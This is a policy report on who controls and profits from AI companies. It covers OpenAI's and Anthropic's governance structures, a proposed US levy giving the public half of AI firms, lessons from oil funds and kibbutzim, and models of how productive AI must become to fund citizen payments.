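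Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the change. In May 2026, a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the finding was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

In June, OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, confidentially filed the first paperwork for a stock-market listing. The company had not decided when to list and thought it "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

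Critics doubt that the foundation's legal powers give it much control. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because no one had seen the non-profit impose its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the company could end up controlling the foundation that is nominally in charge of it.

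The prospect of profit could most obviously influence the foundation through its directors, since many of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was one. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

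Normally, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone chosen for the task, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. OpenAI has to publish very little about its governance, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever come close to overruling one.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic instead created a special class of shares, Class T, in 2023 and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

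*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust's power to elect directors was to grow in stages. That power now covers four of the seven board seats.

The trust cannot give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the listing documents, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it or replace directors who disagreed, but stopping the release would be up to the directors.

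Changing the trust is difficult but possible. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that under the charter in force before the listing, turning Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. When Anthropic set up the trust, it described a fail-safe that let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In October 2026 loops complained that the trust agreement was still unpublished, which made the limits on the trustees hard to check.

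### What changed at the listing

The seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but their Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, which selling new stock cannot dilute. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's vote follows that of the Class A shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

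Until then, the balance between them may depend on the staff. Decisions about one of the trust's four directors face an extra check, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a TechCrunch report. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

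The trust can therefore fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three, while employees may be able to reject the trust's choice for the seventh. This helps explain Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to 凤凰网, the staff can block a candidate but cannot install one of their own. Blocking might be enough, because the chief executive broke tied board votes before the listing. If that rule still applies, an empty seventh seat would favour the founders.

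One of the directors the trust had appointed resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled the seat in late October. For at least five months, its appointees made up half of the board instead of a majority.

The staff vote formalizes part of what happened at OpenAI. If Anthropic's trustees tried to assemble a board that would dismiss a popular chief executive, employees could object by voting instead of resigning en masse. That would be less destructive, but it would also give people who own shares in the company a veto over a body designed to have no financial interest in it.

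In a separate promise about profits, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund rather than giving them to a government. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. If the fund spent 5 percent of that each year, it would spend $3.5 billion annually, or about $10 per American. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

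### Insider control, investor pressure or adaptation?

All three explanations fit part of OpenAI's history. In 2023 insiders prevailed over the board with an investor's help. Investors then used the terms of their funding to press for an end to non-profit control. But some adaptation was reasonable, because a charity could not have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from donors. The foundation also has a large stake that is already valuable, whereas it might have received nothing under the original cap on investors' returns.

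The bargain is hard to accept as ordinary adaptation because its intended beneficiaries had no say. Kibbutz members debated and voted on their own pay reforms, whereas OpenAI's board, managers and investors rewrote a promise the company had made to everyone in 2019. Only two attorneys general and the outside groups that applied pressure represented the public in the negotiation. They saved the non-profit's control, but not its claim on the largest profits.

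Anthropic's trust has kept its formal power and gained more since 2023, which counts in its favour. The founders' new share could protect safety decisions from stock-market investors. Nobody knows yet how the trustees or founders would act if caution became very expensive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

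The public cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees. It also cannot sue the company for neglecting its public purpose, because Delaware law allows only shareholders to do so. Like Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Even the Co-operative Group's six million customers, who had little say over their activists, eventually got a direct vote on its affairs. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the election of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but few voters are likely to choose a candidate based on an AI company's charter.

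## Which lessons carry over from oil, farms and factories to AI?

Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it out, but an AI company can lose its researchers, investors or technical lead within a year. So Alaska and Norway are better guides to managing public money than to how much the public can take from an AI company without shrinking it. Kibbutzim had trouble with members working less and with the most talented people leaving. Members working less matters less if machines do the work, but losing talented people will remain a problem as long as AI companies need researchers.

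### How much of AI's income is rent?

Economic rent is income from an asset beyond what was needed to bring it into use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to find and pump, including a reasonable profit, and sells for $80. The other $50 is rent. A government could take $40 of it and the company would still want to drill.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, call the reasonable profit the "normal return", which is the least that investors would accept for taking an investment's risk. Taxing rent, the profit above the normal return, does not discourage investment as taxing the normal return does. The two are hard to tell apart because a high return may only be compensation for a risk that happened to pay off.

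For example, suppose ten AI start-ups raise $1 billion each. Nine fail and the tenth is soon worth $15 billion. The winner seems to have earned $14 billion of rent. But investors as a group put in $10 billion, and if they needed $13 billion back to make the risk worthwhile, the true rent is only $2 billion. If a government took half of the winner, investors would be left with $7.5 billion, and they would not have invested if they had expected that.

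The R Street Institute similarly describes AI companies' workers and investors as making huge bets that may not pay off. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, adds that AI is not a natural resource, because its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate in competitive global markets. Oil left in the ground this year will still be there next year, but an AI company that stopped spending on research might lose its customers to a cheaper rival in that time.

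Some AI income is probably rent. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that it could come from a market with few competitors, from datasets that nobody can replicate, or from scarce inputs such as rare earths. Makers of computing hardware may also earn monopoly profits. But S. 4825 would not target rent, because it would take half of a robot manufacturer that barely breaks even as well as half of a chipmaker with enormous profit margins.

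The oil funds' most attractive lesson, that the public can take a large share without reducing the total, is therefore weaker for AI.

### Would investors expect a second levy?

A levy on something that already exists cannot change the decision to build it. If the government takes half of a finished data centre, the owners still earn more by running it than by switching it off. For this reason Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected tax on existing capital does less economic damage than a continuing tax on normal returns. This is the best economic argument for a one-time levy on the gains that AI companies have already made.

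Unfortunately, the same argument will be just as good in five years, when the companies have built more data centres. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, in which a government promises not to do something and later has a good reason to do it.

Suppose an investor can put $100 into an AI project that should return $130 or into another industry that should return $115. If the investor sees a probability *p* of another 50 percent levy, the AI project is worth 130 × (1 − 0.5*p*) dollars on average. Once *p* exceeds about 23 percent, the other industry is the better choice. Korinek and Lockwood consider a direct levy on existing capital impractical because fear of a repeat can deter investment in this way and because people can object that the levy is expropriation.

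Under S. 4825, investors would know in advance that more payments would follow the first, because companies would owe the fund a matching share for every share they issued later. Only the first payment would be a one-time levy on past gains, and the rest would be a permanent charge on raising money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the bill, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the bill would make life more predictable for AI companies. They contrast a published law with private deals and sudden orders, such as the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. Investors can plan for a known tax more easily than for a president's next demand. But a predictable tax can still be too high to make an investment worthwhile, and a later Congress could raise it.

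A government can make its promises more believable by making them hard to break. According to the Hoover Institution, the 1935 Social Security Act was meant to build a large reserve from payroll taxes, but Congress largely abandoned the plan within four years. Canada did better with the state pension fund it set up in 1997, which now manages more than C$700 billion. Changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement among the federal government and the provinces.

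The contrast between Alaska's constitutional protection and Alberta's ordinary laws is therefore even more relevant to AI, because rules that are hard to change would also convince investors that the government will not take the other half later.

Korinek and Lockwood see more promise in using tax revenue to buy ownership stakes. If the government bought shares at the market price, as Norway does, investors would have no reason to fear the next purchase. The shares would also work as insurance, since they would probably gain most if AI displaced workers and reduced revenue from wage taxes. The drawback is that buying half of the industry would cost about $7 trillion.

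### Could the companies move away?

A proposed tax in California gives some idea of how people respond to a one-time levy. Proposition 40, on the state's November 2026 ballot, proposed taking 5 percent of the wealth of residents worth at least $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the state's 214 billionaires had left in time to avoid it. Those six would have paid $27 billion of the $100 billion the tax was expected to raise.

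The measure tried to limit such departures by covering anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026. The California Budget & Policy Center thought opponents would probably challenge this rule in court. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* estimated the lasting loss of income tax from departing billionaires at a net $25 billion.

Moving an AI company out of the US is harder than moving home to Nevada. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the U.S. Senate bill would treat the foreign company as American if the American company's former owners held more than half of the foreign company's shares. It would also do so if the combined group was run mainly from the US and had at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there.

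But the bill exempts a group with substantial business in its new home country, so a company could try to qualify by moving staff and data centres there first. And no such rule could stop people from founding the next AI company in London or Toronto.

Moving profits abroad does a company much less good once the public owns shares in it. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026) that companies can shift AI profits between countries through licences, cloud contracts and the location of their intellectual property. If a company books $10 billion of profit in a low-tax country, the US may collect little tax on it, but a fund that owns half of the parent company still owns half of that profit. So the fact that oil cannot move matters most before the government acquires its stake.

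### Votes or steady payments?

Norway turns income from one risky commodity into shares in thousands of companies. As Prospect notes, this makes the country less dependent on oil. An AI fund set up to gain votes in AI companies would instead have to keep its money in one industry.

The AI industry could crash even if the technology succeeds. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the internet in the late 1990s. In such booms, people often invested too much in a useful technology, and share prices then fell. One investment manager expects extra spending on AI infrastructure to total about $7.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030, so investors would need very large profits to get their money back.

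Suppose a $7 trillion fund holds only AI shares and uses Alaska's method of withdrawing a percentage of the fund's five-year average value each year. After four steady years, AI shares fall by 60 percent, leaving the fund with $2.8 trillion. Its five-year average is still $6.16 trillion, so a 5 percent draw comes to $308 billion, or 11 percent of what remains. If prices did not recover and the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a third of its shares within four years, reducing its stake in each company from 50 to 33 percent.

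The one-year average in S. 4825 would protect the shares better, but recipients would get less. After a full year at the lower prices, the draw would be $140 billion, and each person's payment would fall from about $1,020 to $410.

The fund could reduce the problem by selling some AI shares in advance and buying other assets. The table assumes that those other assets lose 10 percent in the same crash.

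| Part of fund in AI shares | Stake in each AI company | Fund after the crash | Draw on five-year average | Draw as a share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | $2.80 trillion | $308 billion | 11.0% |
| 50% | 25% | $4.55 trillion | $326 billion | 7.2% |
| 20% | 10% | $5.60 trillion | $336 billion | 6.0% |

The most diversified fund could keep making payments without quickly selling off its holdings, but with 10 percent of the votes it could not block anything alone. Selling trillions of dollars of AI shares would also push down their price. An ordinary American index fund would be a poor replacement for them because AI companies already make up so much of it.

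Even without a crash, the fund would have to choose between raising cash and keeping its votes. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) estimates that technology companies typically pay dividends of roughly a tenth of the 5 percent that Sanders promises, and argues that forcing them to pay more would slow their growth.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the public's stake would be so large that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing its influence. They are partly right, because a fund whose stake had fallen to 30 percent would often still be the largest shareholder, but it would have lost its guaranteed power to block a majority vote. Sanders does not seem to want any sales, since Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell its shares.

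Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares. Nauru borrowed against its trust's buildings and lost them to creditors, and the risk is greater with AI shares because their prices can change quickly. If a $7 trillion fund lost 60 percent of its value, a $2 trillion loan against it would go from 29 percent of the fund to 71 percent.

### If machines do the work

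Kibbutz members who shared everything had little reason to work an extra evening. Sharing a server's earnings among 342 million people does not slow the server down, so ordinary free-riding should matter less as machines do more of the work.

But the people who build AI can still leave. The first payment under S. 4825 would roughly halve the value of shares that employees already held. A researcher with $10 million in company shares would be left with about $5 million, while a laboratory in another country could offer shares without that loss. In the kibbutzim, too, the most skilled members were more likely to leave, and OpenAI's staff revolt in 2023 showed how much power researchers have when they threaten to leave together. A public owner would therefore have to let researchers keep much of the profit, at least until AI can do most of their work.

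Another kind of free-riding, leaving oversight to others, also gets worse with so many owners. Somebody has to read the fund's accounts, question its commissioners and notice when they favour a friend, but an American who did that work would get only one 342-millionth of the benefit. At Britain's Co-operative Group, no more than 1.5 percent of members voted even after they got a direct vote, and voting takes much less effort than checking accounts.

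### Would citizens lose their leverage?

AI could weaken the public's position in a more basic way. Trammell and Ho set out an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Industrial economies needed large numbers of workers who could read and who lived close together in cities.
2. These workers could organise and strike, so the people in power had good reason to give them votes and public services.
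3. If AI and robots do nearly all the work, a strike no longer costs anyone much.
4. Governments may then stop protecting the interests of people whose labour they do not need.

Tax revenue could weaken the public's position further. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the largest share of national output that a government can raise by taxing wages. If wages make up a share *w* of output, and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum is

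*w* / (1 + *εw*)

If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of output when wages make up two-thirds of the economy, roughly their share today. If wages fall to a tenth of the economy, the maximum drops to about 9.5 percent. A government in that position would care much more about AI companies than about workers.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an extreme case in which AI systems own the economy's capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. The government would have to tax that capital every year. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year and people are less willing to wait for their share, the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent. This reverses the usual advice against taxing capital repeatedly, partly because the AI systems in the model save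 the same share of output whatever the tax rate.

Trammell and Ho think the lost-leverage argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already spends heavily on people whose labour employers do not value much, including many who are elderly, disabled or destitute. Trammell and Ho argue that this spending can continue because rich citizens have reasons to enforce taxes on one another. If one of them evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that force that person to pay.

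Pensioners show that people who do not work can keep political support, but they are not a full test. They once worked, today's workers expect to become pensioners, and wages still provide much of the tax revenue. Nobody knows whether the same support would survive if almost everyone's labour lost its value at once.

If the argument is right, a state fund would help less than it seems, because the state would hold the votes and could stop the payments. Shares in citizens' own names would be harder to take away, but people would still depend on courts to enforce their rights. This is why Trammell and Ho discuss giving citizens a physical way to switch off some of the machinery. It would replace the power to strike, but a careless or hostile person could also use it to shut off a hospital's electricity.

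### How productive would AI have to become?

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to be to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11 percent of national output. The model divides the economy into tasks machines can do and tasks they cannot. In the model, AI makes machines better at the tasks they can already do, but does not automate more tasks or create new jobs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the US |
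| --- | --- | --- |
| *γ* | AI's productivity on tasks machines can do, compared with automation before AI | To be found |
| *b* | Cost of the payments as a share of output | 11% |
| *Θ* | Share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership | 14.5% |
| *c* | Share of that income lost to running and compliance costs | 60% |
| *a* | Share of tasks machines can do | 42% |
| *σ* | How easily one task can replace another | 0.66 |
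| *κ* | Capital divided by yearly output | About 3.3 |
| *A* | General productivity | About 1.07 |

The payments become affordable when AI's productivity reaches

*γ* = (*b* / [*Θ*(1 − *c*)*R*])^*σ*, where *R* = *a*^(1/*σ*) × (*Aκ*)^(1 − 1/*σ*)

*R*, the share of output that the machines would earn without AI, is 14 percent. Costs use up 60 percent of that, and the public captures 14.5 percent of the remaining 5.6 percent of output, or about 0.8 percent of output. The payments would cost 11 percent of output, so public revenue would have to rise to about 13.5 times that amount. Because revenue rises faster than productivity in the model, AI would have to be about 5.6 times (13.5 to the power of 0.66) as productive as earlier automation.

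If the public captured 33 percent of AI income, the threshold would fall to 3.2. The table applies the same formula to higher rates. Its last column shows how much AI income would be needed for the public's share to cover the payments.

| Public capture | AI productivity needed | Machine income needed, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 55% |
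| 100% | 1.6 | 28% |

Raising capture from 14.5 to 33 percent lowers the threshold by 2.4, while raising it further to 100 percent lowers the threshold by only another 1.6. Nayebi concludes that governments should focus on reaching a moderate level of capture and that full nationalisation would add much less.

The first result would require machines to earn 190 percent of national output (last column), which is impossible. At today's capture rate and costs, the public gets 5.8 cents of each dollar machines earn, so payments could not exceed about $6,300 per adult even if machines earned all of national output. The equations also imply, oddly, that more productive AI reduces total output if the amounts of machinery and labour stay the same.

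The figures of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore unreliable estimates of how good AI has to become. But the arithmetic strengthens Nayebi's broader argument that better technology is not enough, because on these assumptions no improvement in AI could fund the full payments unless the public captured more of the income or costs fell.

Public ownership could raise the capture rate. Suppose the government keeps taxing AI income at 14.5 percent and also owns part of what is left. A 5 percent stake, like the one Altman reportedly offered, would raise total capture to only about 19 percent. Reaching 33 percent would take a stake of about 22 percent, and a 50 percent stake would bring the total to 57 percent. In practice these stakes would capture less, because much of the income would go to businesses that use AI rather than the companies that make it. Nayebi warns that a levy that deters investment or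 drives companies abroad can raise the official rate without raising the amount collected.

### Which public owns it?

The U.S. Senate bill describes AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence" but directs the payments to "the American people", who make up about 4 percent of humanity. If the fund's $350 billion a year were divided among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 a year, compared with $1,020 if it were divided among Americans alone.

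Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the public deserves a share because AI models would be worthless without the public's data. That argument applies equally to a Brazilian novelist or an Indian programmer whose work is in the training data. Nayebi adds other possible claimants, including supply-chain workers and communities that provide energy and minerals, and stresses that being able to tax a company does not give a country the only moral claim to its profits.

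Every lasting arrangement in earlier sections limited who could take part. Alaska pays only residents, kibbutzim vote on applicants, and Mondragon's foreign factory workers are not members. The lesson that existing owners are reluctant to admit new ones probably applies even more strongly to AI, because most of the world would be excluded.

Norway already owns part of the AI industry. Its sovereign wealth fund held at least $220 billion of shares in the seven largest American technology companies in November 2025. If AI accounted for half of that value, S. 4825 would transfer about $55 billion, or almost $10,000 per Norwegian, from the fund to the American public.

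Other countries could not simply copy the American levy. If two governments each insisted on owning half of the same company, private shareholders would have nothing left. Taxes are easier to divide among countries. Under formulary allocation, a company that made 30 percent of its sales in Europe could pay European taxes on 30 percent of its worldwide profit. Nayebi lists this method among several options, including royalties and internationally governed funds, but does not choose among them.

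Governments can also buy stakes in AI companies early. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, and that China has invested in its own AI companies for more than a decade. Britain's fund amounts to about £7 per resident. Poorer countries that mainly import AI would struggle to invest even that much per resident, and they have less power than the US to tax the companies that sell it to them.
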